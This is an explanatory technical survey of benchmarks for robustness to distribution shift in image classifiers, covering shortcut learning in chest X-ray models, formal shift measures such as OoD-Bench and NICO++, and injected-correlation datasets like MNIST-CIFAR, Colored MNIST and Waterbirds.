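# Choosing Realistic Benchmarks for Robustness to Distribution Shift: Injected Spurious Correlations and Naturally Arising Shifts

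## What a distribution-shift benchmark is and what is in dispute

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on, and it often lowers the model's accuracy. Such a shift can occur when a hospital installs a classifier trained on other hospitals' images, or when a wildlife agency puts up cameras at a new site. Researchers compare methods for handling these shifts on benchmarks, which are shared datasets with a fixed test. Some benchmarks record shifts that arise in real use. Others contain shifts that researchers created by hand, for instance by pasting birds onto misleading backgrounds. Researchers disagree about how much a good score on each kind of benchmark proves.

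### A pneumonia classifier that recognized the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai and a network in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia. One network, trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai, reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two systems but 0.815 on patients from Indiana, which had supplied none of its training images. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

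Much of the higher figure came from identifying the hospital where an image was taken. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the image, therefore scores 0.861 on the pooled test. Within each hospital, where that ranking can't help, the network scored only 0.805 and 0.733. A separate network identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department had scanners from different makers, and a network distinguished the two departments' images without error.

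To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only the share of pneumonia cases that came from each. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on the two training hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 at Indiana. Strengthening the link between hospital and disease thus raised the network's score on the training hospitals and lowered it at Indiana, although the Indiana figures are rough because they rest on only 39 pneumonia cases. Networks trained on a single hospital did about as well at Indiana as on patients from their own hospital, so the failure came from pooling two hospitals with very different rates of disease.

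Later work on COVID-19 found the same weakness. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that networks still exploited the source of the data after the images were cropped to the lungs and several known giveaways were removed. It suggests this could happen if a particular X-ray machine is used in a COVID-19 ward, because the machine's signature in an image would then indicate the label. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* found that networks generalized between institutions when the X-ray devices had the same type of response function (the way a device turns radiation into grey levels) and failed when the types differed. The failures may therefore be due to the change of device rather than the change of hospital.

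### The basic terms

Data from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). For the pooled network, new NIH patients are ID and Indiana patients are OOD.

A domain is a source or condition of data collection, such as one hospital, camera site, year or image style. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications, treat all the data as a mixture of domains. Each domain $d$ has its own distribution $P_d$, and

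$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d,$$

where the weights $q_d$ give each domain's share. If every test domain has a training weight of zero, the model faces only new domains. If the test domains all occur in training but in other proportions, Koh and colleagues speak of subpopulation shift.

A core feature is one that a model is meant to use to solve the task, such as clouding in the lung. A spurious correlation is a link between some other feature and the label that holds in the training data but may fail elsewhere, such as the link between the metal token and pneumonia. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes this distinction by splitting the input $x$, with label $y$, into two parts, $x^c$ and $x^s$. The part $x^c$ is core if $P^{\text{train}}(x^c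 \mid y) = P^{\text{test}}(x^c \mid y)$, and $x^s$ is spurious if $P^{\text{train}}(x^s \mid y) \neq P^{\text{test}}(x^s \mid y)$. Under this definition, nobody can tell from the training data alone whether a feature is spurious, because that also depends on the test data.

A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land. Groups also occur in datasets where nobody designed them. CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, contains very few blond men, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that a model meant to predict hair colour typically learns to use gender.

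Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the model $f$ that minimizes the average error on the $n$ training examples,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Nothing in this sum separates core features from spurious ones. Anything that lowers the average is welcome.

Average accuracy can hide a model's failure on a small group. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 test pictures show a bird on its usual background, and that a model classifies birds by the background alone. Its average accuracy is 95%, but its accuracy on waterbirds on land is zero. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is therefore zero.

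In domain generalization, a method trains on some domains and must predict well on a domain not seen in training. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the method also gets unlabelled data from the test domain during training (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*). For the X-ray classifier, adaptation would mean that Indiana supplies a batch of its images, without diagnoses, before training ends. A hospital can sometimes do that, but a method that needs such images solves an easier problem than one that doesn't.

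### The parts of a benchmark

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) defines a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric for ranking methods. For distribution shift, it helps to also specify the split and the rules on what a method may use.

The split decides which data the model learns from and which data test it. Zech's network scored 0.931 on X-rays when the test patients came from the training hospitals and 0.815 when they came from Indiana. The metric matters just as much, as the bird example shows. The rules are the easiest part for a paper to leave vague. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz complain that some papers omit how they chose the settings for their training methods, so readers cannot rule out tuning on the test data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that the usual definition of the task does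 not address pretrained weights. Most image classifiers start from a network already trained on a large photo collection, which may include images similar to those in the "unseen" domain.

### Three kinds of dataset

An injected-correlation dataset contains a spurious correlation of known strength that its makers added deliberately. Each MNIST-CIFAR image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and in the training data the digit predicts the label. Each Waterbirds image shows a bird pasted onto a land or water background.

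A multi-domain collection has the same classes in several styles or from several sources, and the tester holds out one style or source. Office-Home, for example, shows 65 categories of objects as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs.

In a deployment dataset, the training and test data come from different sources or times, and a model in use would have to transfer from one to the other. For example, Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue slides for detecting tumours, takes its test slides from a hospital that supplied none of the training slides.

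Papers label these datasets inconsistently. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) places Waterbirds and Office-Home under "natural datasets", next to Camelyon17, while Koh and colleagues list Waterbirds among datasets with synthetic transformations. The photographs in Waterbirds are real, but a person decided which bird went on which background, and that decision creates the shift. When a paper uses the word "natural", it helps to check whether it describes the images or the shift.

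### The case for constructed sets and the case against

The main argument for constructed datasets is that researchers can control the shortcut, and Pagliardini and colleagues use synthetic data for this reason, with other data to judge real-world performance. On MNIST-CIFAR, their ordinary model scored 50.0% on a two-class test in which the digit was random, no better than chance, because it had learned the digit and nothing about cars or trucks. A drop in performance at a new hospital is harder to explain. Zech and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as the mix of patients and a looser standard for labelling pneumonia at Mount Sinai. Their best evidence came from the 20,000-patient groups, where they set the correlation themselves, in effect injecting it into real X-rays, and this is a good argument for constructed datasets.

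Critics reply that deployed models don't encounter digits pasted onto photographs, and that hardly anyone needs a model that learns from clip art and then sorts photographs. A method may do well on such a test because it suits that particular test. Koh and colleagues grant that constructed datasets allow clean analysis, and they offer WILDS as a complement, not a replacement. But they point to earlier work in which models withstood image corruptions and still failed on new datasets, and to a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images. More recent results point the same way. *ODP Bench* (2025) compared techniques for predicting how well a model will do on OOD data. Most worked on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. *An Analysis of Model Robustness* (2025) found that vision-language models such as CLIP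 and LLaVA coped with shifts on simple datasets but deteriorated on complex, real-world ones, although the task also gets harder along with the shift in that comparison.

Theory may also explain why a method that does best on one dataset falls behind on another. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), methods that use group labels or compare simple statistics across domains have an advantage when the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly, like the colour in Colored MNIST (digits whose colour hints at the label) or the background in Waterbirds. The subtler shifts in multi-domain collections can break the conditions those methods need. This is the paper's interpretation of earlier benchmark results, not a direct test.

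Despite this, the constructed sets are still in use. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes Waterbirds as a widely used benchmark, and *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) uses both Waterbirds and Colored MNIST.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested their method, D-BAT, on all three kinds of dataset, which allows a rough check. D-BAT trains a second model to agree with the first on the training data and disagree with it on unlabelled OOD data. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for single models.

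| Dataset | Kind | ERM | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR | Injected correlation | 50.0 | 73.3 |
| Waterbirds | Injected correlation | 86.0 | 88.7 |
| Office-Home | Multi-domain collection | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Camelyon17 | Deployment dataset | 80.3 | 93.1 |

The gain on MNIST-CIFAR recurred at about half the size on the hospital data, but on Office-Home the difference is within the noise. An artificial test can therefore indicate a real gain, but the size of the gain on one dataset does not reliably predict its size on another. These results cover only one method, and to produce them it used unlabelled images from the test distribution, which ERM does not use.

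### Resemblance and measurement

The dispute over realism conflates whether a benchmark resembles deployment with whether it measures the property it is meant to measure. These questions need separate answers. MNIST-CIFAR, for example, does not resemble any deployment, but it measures reliance on a shortcut very directly.

The opposite case is easier to overlook. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment, and Zech and colleagues warn that a classifier may learn to detect the tube. That classifier may still pass a test on real data from a new hospital, because doctors there also treat patients with tubes. But it would miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who are the ones that need a diagnosis. Under the formal definition above, the tube counts as a core feature if it goes with the disease equally often in both hospitals, although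 no doctor would accept it as one.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this fault is common. They audited leading OOD datasets and found that on most of them, models with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. They reason that if using spurious correlations hurt a model's accuracy under the shift, the pattern should disappear. The audit included datasets from WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), so taking data from a realistic source did not prevent the problem.

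In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found coherent subsets of the OOD data in widely used benchmarks on which the pattern does not hold. They dispute the view that such datasets show harmful shortcuts to be rare in practice.

Benchmarks with the same stated purpose can also rank methods in conflicting ways. Bell and colleagues compared published results for 22 methods and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs sorted by context. Both benchmarks are meant to test robustness to spurious correlations, so results on either one alone are weak evidence of robustness.

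The type of shift also limits what a result can support. Liu, Wang and colleagues observe that existing benchmarks implicitly focus on covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same, and that findings about methods can fail when that relation changes. Mount Sinai's looser standard for labelling pneumonia changes that relation, because the same X-ray could count as pneumonia there and as healthy in Indiana.

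## First step: stating which shift the model will face

Anyone choosing a benchmark should first write down how the training data will differ from the data the model will face in use. A method that helps with one shift often does nothing for another, so a benchmark with the wrong shift can favour the wrong method. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022), which measures the shifts in image datasets, likewise recommends that people who design methods investigate the shift first, because the best treatment may depend on it.

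A useful statement of the shift is more specific than "the model will go to a new hospital." For a pneumonia classifier, it might specify that the new hospital supplied no training images, that its scanners come from another maker, that 5% of its patients have pneumonia compared with 34% in the training data, and that its radiologists apply a stricter standard. Few benchmarks contain all four changes.

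### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let $x$ be the input and $y$ the label. The joint distribution $p(x, y)$ gives the probability of each combination, and it factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y).$$

*NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) separates covariate shift from concept shift by factoring the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y as P(X)P(Y|X). Label shift comes from the other factoring, P(Y)P(X|Y).

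| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | X-ray example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | A new scanner produces darker images |
| Label shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | Pneumonia is rarer |
| Concept shift | $p(y \mid x)$ | Possibly $p(x)$ | Radiologists label the same image differently |

These types of shift overlap. Suppose a cloudy patch appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. At Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2%, a patient with the patch has pneumonia with probability 0.81. At the NIH rate of 1.2%, the probability is 0.09. Label shift therefore changes $p(y \mid x)$ even when every radiologist follows the same standard, so a drop in $p(y \mid x)$ alone doesn't show that the labelling standard differs.

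The type of shift also depends on what $x$ stands for. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label in both training and test pictures. The shift is therefore a covariate shift if $x$ is the whole picture, because $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same, but $p(y \mid x)$ changes a great deal if $x$ is only the background. For spurious correlations, it therefore helps to describe the shift in terms of particular features.

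### Four kinds of subpopulation shift

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, do this for subpopulation shift. They divide an input into core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and an attribute $a$, such as the background, and rewrite the prediction with Bayes' theorem:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

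They assume the first factor stays the same between training and test. The second factor can bias a model through the attribute, and the third through the class. This gives four basic categories, where $a'$ is another attribute value and $y'$ is another class.

| Category | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | $p(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg p(a \mid x_{\text{core}})$ | The two are equal |
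| Attribute imbalance | $p(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg p(a' \mid y, x_{\text{core}})$ | The two are equal |
| Class imbalance | $p(y) \gg p(y')$ | The two are equal |
| Attribute generalization | $p(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) = 0$ | $p(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) > 0$ |

In bird classification, attribute imbalance means that land backgrounds outnumber water backgrounds for every type of bird, and class imbalance means that landbirds outnumber waterbirds. Attribute generalization means that the test set contains a background, such as a city, that does not appear in the training set.

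Real datasets mix these shifts. The largest of the four groups in Waterbirds has 3,498 of the 4,795 training images and the smallest has 56, so the dataset has class and attribute imbalance as well as its well-known spurious correlation. A method can therefore improve its score by correcting the class imbalance.

Yang and colleagues measure each category with simple statistics. For spurious correlation they use the normalized mutual information between attribute $A$ and label $Y$,

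$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)},$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. It is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when each determines the other. With two equally common backgrounds that match the bird 95% of the time, it is 0.71. For the two imbalances they use entropy divided by its maximum, so that 1 means perfect balance. For attribute generalization they only check whether the test contains a group that is missing from training.

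These statistics don't require a trained network, but they only cover attributes that someone has annotated, so they can't reveal a scanner signature that nobody recorded.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye and colleagues try to measure shift without such annotations. They compare a training distribution $p$ with a test distribution $q$, and they consider features $z$ that do not determine the label. They put the features that occur in only one of the two distributions into a set $S$, and those that occur in both into a set $T$:

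$$S = \{z : p(z)\,q(z) = 0\}, \qquad T = \{z : p(z)\,q(z) \neq 0\}.$$

Diversity shift measures the probability that falls on unshared features:

$$D_{\text{div}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz.$$

Correlation shift measures how far the shared features change their relation to the label:

$$D_{\text{cor}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}\bigl|p(y \mid z)-q(y \mid z)\bigr|\,dz.$$

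The square root reduces the weight of features that rarely appear. Both measures lie between 0 and 1. Their definitions assume that the labelling rule is the same in training and test, so neither measure covers the radiologists with the stricter standard. They also assume that there is no label shift, although Ye and colleagues note that reweighting the examples beforehand can remove it.

A bird classifier might be trained on pictures in which half the backgrounds are water and half are land, with the background matching the bird 95% of the time. In the test pictures, 40% of the backgrounds are water, 40% are land and 20% are a city, and the water and land backgrounds match the bird only 50% of the time. Half of the city pictures show waterbirds, so both classes remain equally common.

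Only the city background is unshared, so

$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|0-0.2| = 0.10.$$

For water and for land, $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.447$. The two label probabilities each move by 0.45, from 0.95 to 0.50 and from 0.05 to 0.50, which makes 0.90 in total. Hence

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.447 \times 0.90 + 0.447 \times 0.90) \approx 0.40.$$

Correlation shift dominates, and a benchmark such as Waterbirds would be a closer match than a collection of new styles.

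If the city share rises to 0.6, with 0.2 each for water and land, diversity shift rises to 0.30 and correlation shift falls to 0.28, even though the shortcut is as unreliable as before on the backgrounds where it applies. Ye and colleagues observed the same trade-off in their experiments. Diversity shift also approaches 0.5 as the city share approaches 1, but jumps to 1.0 when the share is exactly 1, because water and land are then unshared as well. An estimate can therefore depend heavily on how small a probability counts as zero.

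### How to estimate the two measures

Nobody has a list of the features $z$ in a photograph, so Ye and colleagues let a neural network find them.

1. They train a network to tell whether an example comes from the training or the test distribution. The network has a feature extractor, which sees only the image, and a classifier, which sees the extracted features and the label.
2. They keep the extracted features and estimate how densely the training and test examples occupy each region, by kernel density estimation (placing a small bump of probability on every example and adding up the bumps).
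3. They assign regions where either density is close to zero to $S$ and the rest to $T$.
4. They approximate the two integrals by random sampling.

In the first step, the classifier that distinguishes training data from test data needs the label as an input. In Colored MNIST, each colour can be as common in the training data as in the test data, with only the pairing of colour and label differing. A network given only the colour could not tell the two datasets apart.

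Ye and colleagues tested the procedure on versions of Colored MNIST. They set the link between colour and label to 0.1 in training and to 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1 in testing. The estimated correlation shift was 0.67, 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.00, respectively, and the diversity shift stayed at zero. If those settings are the share of digits whose colour matches the label, the formula gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the estimates are in the right order but somewhat low. When the test digits were blue, a colour absent from training, diversity shift rose to 0.93. Two general-purpose distances between distributions barely changed when the correlation did.

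### Where common datasets fall

The table compares the original study's published estimates with the revised ones from the *OoD-Bench* code release, which sets density thresholds separately for each dataset.

| Dataset | Diversity, original | Correlation, original | Diversity, revised | Correlation, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
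| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Office-Home | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| NICO | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| CelebA | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

Terra Incognita has wildlife photographs from four camera locations. PACS and DomainNet, like Office-Home, show the same classes in several styles. NICO is the predecessor of NICO++. ImageNet-V2 is a newer version of the photo collection ImageNet, and the estimate compares the two.

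Most of these sets have almost entirely one kind of shift. Camelyon17 has mostly the same kind as PACS, although it consists of hospital slides and PACS consists partly of drawings. The division between diversity and correlation shift therefore does not match the division between realistic and artificial data. ImageNet-V2 has considerable correlation shift, even though people can hardly tell its images from those in ImageNet.

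The values for NICO and CelebA describe particular splits. In the NICO split, one training domain has 400 vehicles and 10 animals on snow, and the test set has 10 vehicles and 90 animals on snow. As with Waterbirds, the researchers chose the correlation, so dividing the same photographs differently would produce a different shift.

A high shift estimate doesn't mean a dataset is hard either. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, ERM scored 94.7% on Camelyon17 and 63.3% on Office-Home, whose estimated shift is far smaller. The accuracy gap is partly due to the number of classes, which is two in Camelyon17 and 65 in Office-Home. Ye and colleagues therefore use the measures to predict which methods may do better, not how difficult a dataset is.

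### Methods that gain on one shift and not another

Ye and colleagues compared 15 methods with ERM on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. No method consistently outperformed ERM on both groups. VREx, which penalizes differences in error between training domains, scored 56.3% on Colored MNIST, compared with 29.9% for ERM. On Terra Incognita, it scored 40.7%, compared with 42.6% for ERM.

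Their ranking is crude because it ignores the size of each gain or loss. A method gains a point on a dataset if its accuracy lies above ERM's error bar and loses one if it lies below. MMD, a method that aligns the features of different domains, totals +2 under diversity shift. But it earned one of its points for a lead of 0.2 percentage points on PACS, where ERM's error bar rounds to zero, and it trailed ERM by 4.3 percentage points on Terra Incognita. Under correlation shift, two methods rank above ERM, but only because of their results on Colored MNIST. On CelebA and NICO, no method was much better than ERM.

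Yang and colleagues tested 20 methods, including ERM, on 12 datasets and trained more than 10,000 models. Without attribute labels, the methods improved worst-group accuracy under spurious correlation and class imbalance, barely improved it under attribute imbalance, and did not improve it under attribute generalization. DFR, which retrains the final classifier on balanced data, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.1% to 89.0%. On Living17, which tests classes on subtypes absent from training, DFR scored 26.3% and ERM scored 27.7%. Anyone who expects new kinds of input should give the Waterbirds result little weight.

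The name of a dataset is not enough to identify the shift. The two studies used different metrics and different data from CelebA, and their results seem to disagree. In Yang and colleagues' test, GroupDRO, a method that gives more weight to groups with high error, raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 68.3%. Ye and colleagues found almost no gain in average accuracy. Without attribute labels, GroupDRO treats each hair colour as a group, so it can correct the shortage of blond people in the full dataset. Ye and colleagues' subset has equal numbers of each class, so there is no such shortage to correct.

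Real data may also contain both shifts at once. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) criticizes the habit of studying them separately and adds coloured squares to OOD datasets to vary the correlation while diversity shift is present. A narrow test can still be useful if the claim is equally narrow. In *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues removed connected regions from the training data of 40 numerical prediction tasks and tested models inside those regions. Their spline-based model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a standard method that combines decision trees. They state that the study concerns only diversity shift.

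### The NICO++ measures

Zhang and colleagues measure covariate shift and concept shift instead. Let $L_{\text{tr}}(h_1, h_2)$ be the average disagreement between two classifiers on the training distribution, and $L_{\text{te}}(h_1, h_2)$ the same on the test distribution. Covariate shift is the largest difference that any pair of classifiers from a set $H$ can produce:

$$M_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{h_1,h_2 \in H} \bigl|L_{\text{tr}}(h_1,h_2) - L_{\text{te}}(h_1,h_2)\bigr|.$$

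If $H$ contains every possible classifier and disagreement counts as 0 or 1, this equals $\frac{1}{2}\int |p(x)-q(x)|\,dx$. For concept shift, they compare the training labelling rule $f_{\text{tr}}$ with the test labelling rule $f_{\text{te}}$:

$$M_{\text{cpt}}^{\max} = \max\bigl\{L_{\text{tr}}(f_{\text{tr}},f_{\text{te}}),\; L_{\text{te}}(f_{\text{tr}},f_{\text{te}})\bigr\}.$$

They also report the smaller of the two disagreements. They then prove that the test error $\varepsilon_{\text{te}}$ of any classifier $h$ in $H$ satisfies

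$$\varepsilon_{\text{te}}(h) \geq M_{\text{cpt}}^{\max} - M_{\text{cov}} - \varepsilon_{\text{tr}}(h),$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}$ is its training error. If concept shift is large, a model that fits the training data must fail on the test, whatever the method. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark has a large covariate shift and a small concept shift. NICO++, with 0.338 and 0.192, does best on both counts, although the same team designed the dataset and the measures. PACS has 0.325 and 0.537, and Office-Home 0.238 and 0.505.

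In the three-background example, the exact NICO++ measures give quite different results from those of OoD-Bench. With the bird and its background together as the input, covariate shift is 0.55. Concept shift is zero because the bird determines the label throughout. The change that OoD-Bench reports as a correlation shift of 0.40 is part of the covariate shift here. A dataset with low concept shift can therefore still have misleading correlations.

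### Why the numbers depend on the network

In practice, Zhang and colleagues estimate the labelling rules by training one network on the training domains and another on the test domains. This is a serious weakness, because a network's errors can be counted as concept shift. If the first network learns only the background in the bird data, it is wrong on about half the test pictures, so the estimated concept shift is about 0.5 when the true value is zero. The high values for PACS may have a similar cause, since a drawing and a photograph of a dog carry the same label. They may largely reflect networks that fail on a new style, which is the failure the benchmark should test.

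OoD-Bench has the same kind of problem, because its result depends on the features that the network extracts. *Explore and Exploit the Diverse Knowledge in Model Zoo for Domain Generalization* (2023) expresses diversity shift as $F_{\text{div}}(\phi, e, e')$, a function of two domains $e$ and $e'$ and of the pretrained feature extractor $\phi$. A number for the shift in PACS is therefore incomplete without the name of the extractor.

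Ye and colleagues reply that any network with enough capacity should give similar results. They report stable estimates across architectures, but their detailed figures include a diversity shift of 2.68 for a PACS split, measured with one alternative network, even though the measure cannot exceed 1. Revising the software also halved the estimated correlation shift of ImageNet-V2 and changed the estimate for Office-Home from mostly diversity shift to an even mixture of the two. Zhang and colleagues also object that the method must separate the features that determine the label from those that don't, which may be impossible.

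The two approaches can give very different results for wildlife photographs. Terra Incognita has nearly the highest possible diversity shift in OoD-Bench, while iWildCam, a larger set of camera-trap pictures in WILDS, has the lowest covariate shift of the eight datasets that Zhang and colleagues list. The datasets and their splits differ, but the main change in both is new camera locations.

The measures can distinguish Colored MNIST from Terra Incognita. A difference of 0.1 between two datasets is too small to justify choosing one over the other, unless their order stays the same with several feature extractors. The measures also require labelled data from both sides of the shift, and a hospital that has not yet installed a classifier may have no labelled images. In that case, the person choosing the benchmark has to fill in the written statement by asking the hospital about its scanners,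 its patients and its standard for a diagnosis.

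## Datasets with an injected correlation: MNIST-CIFAR, Colored MNIST and Waterbirds

Whoever injects a correlation into a dataset chooses the shift, so they don't have to estimate it. MNIST-CIFAR, Colored MNIST and Waterbirds differ mainly in how strong the injected correlation is, and much of what can be concluded from a score depends on that strength.

### MNIST-CIFAR

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built MNIST-CIFAR to study simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. They combined MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs:

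1. They took the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, and cars and trucks from CIFAR-10.
2. They padded each digit to the size of a photograph and copied it into all three colour channels.
3. They stacked a 0 on a car for one class and a 1 on a truck for the other.

MNIST-CIFAR has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 64 pixels high and 32 wide. The digit is a simpler feature than the vehicle.

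Ordinary test accuracy can't show which half of the image a network uses, because the two halves always agree. Shah and colleagues therefore replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly drawn image, keeping the other half and the label. If randomizing the digit reduces a network to guessing, and randomizing the photograph changes nothing, the network relies on the digit alone. All four standard image networks they tested behaved this way. Each reached 100% accuracy on the ordinary test, and randomizing the photographs had no visible effect even on the distribution of the networks' numerical scores. A network trained on the photographs without the digits reached 95.4% accuracy, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

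In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) repeated the experiment with the digit matching the vehicle in 100%, 99% or 95% of the training images. In their test data, all four combinations of digit and vehicle were equally common. When the match was 100%, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. This fits the 50.0% average that ERM scored in the tests by Pagliardini and colleagues, because the network gets every matching image right and every mismatched image wrong.

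When the correlation was 99% or 95%, the small share of counterexamples was enough to prevent the total failure. The networks learned to recognize the vehicles well, and they did even better when a black area replaced the digit.

That may not hold for every kind of data. Shah and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial numerical data, where a simple feature predicted the label correctly 95% of the time and several complex ones always did. The networks still used only the simple feature and reached about 95% test accuracy, although they reached 100% once that feature was removed.

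### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, made a dataset in which the core feature is less reliable than the spurious one. They generated each example as follows:

1. Give the digit a preliminary label, $\tilde{y} = 0$ for 0 to 4 and $\tilde{y} = 1$ for 5 to 9.
2. Flip $\tilde{y}$ with probability 0.25 to get the final label $y$.
3. Flip $y$ with probability $p^e$ to get a colour code $z$. The value of $p^e$ is 0.2 in one training domain, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test domain.
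4. Colour the digit red if $z = 1$ and green if $z = 0$.

A classifier that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in every domain. One that uses only colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. When shape and colour disagree in the training data, colour is right more often, so a model that minimizes average training error should rely on colour and score about 85% in training and 10% in testing.

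| Model | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Ideal shape-only classifier | 75 | 75 |

Arjovsky and colleagues designed Colored MNIST to test invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method that looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every training domain. Colour fails this requirement because its reliability as a predictor of the label differs between the two training domains.

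*Fishr* (Rame, Dancette and Cord, 2021) also gives 75% as the score of a model that ignores colour. A test score well above 75% should worry a reader, because the extra accuracy could only come from the reversed colour correlation, and a method can't learn the reversal without information from the test domain.

Several datasets are called "Colored MNIST". The version that Kirichenko and colleagues used has five classes and five colours, and its test digits have random colours. Scores on it are not comparable with scores on the version whose test colours are reversed.

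### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds from two collections of real photographs:

1. They took bird pictures from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection (CUB), which gives the species and the exact outline of each bird.
2. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all others as landbirds.
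3. They cut out each bird along its outline and pasted it onto a scene from the Places collection. The water scenes show oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo and broadleaf forests.
4. In the training set, they put 95% of each type of bird on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, they put half of each type on each background.

*Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the resulting group sizes:

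| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

Published group sizes need a check, because Kirichenko and colleagues give the same training numbers but assign them to the wrong groups.

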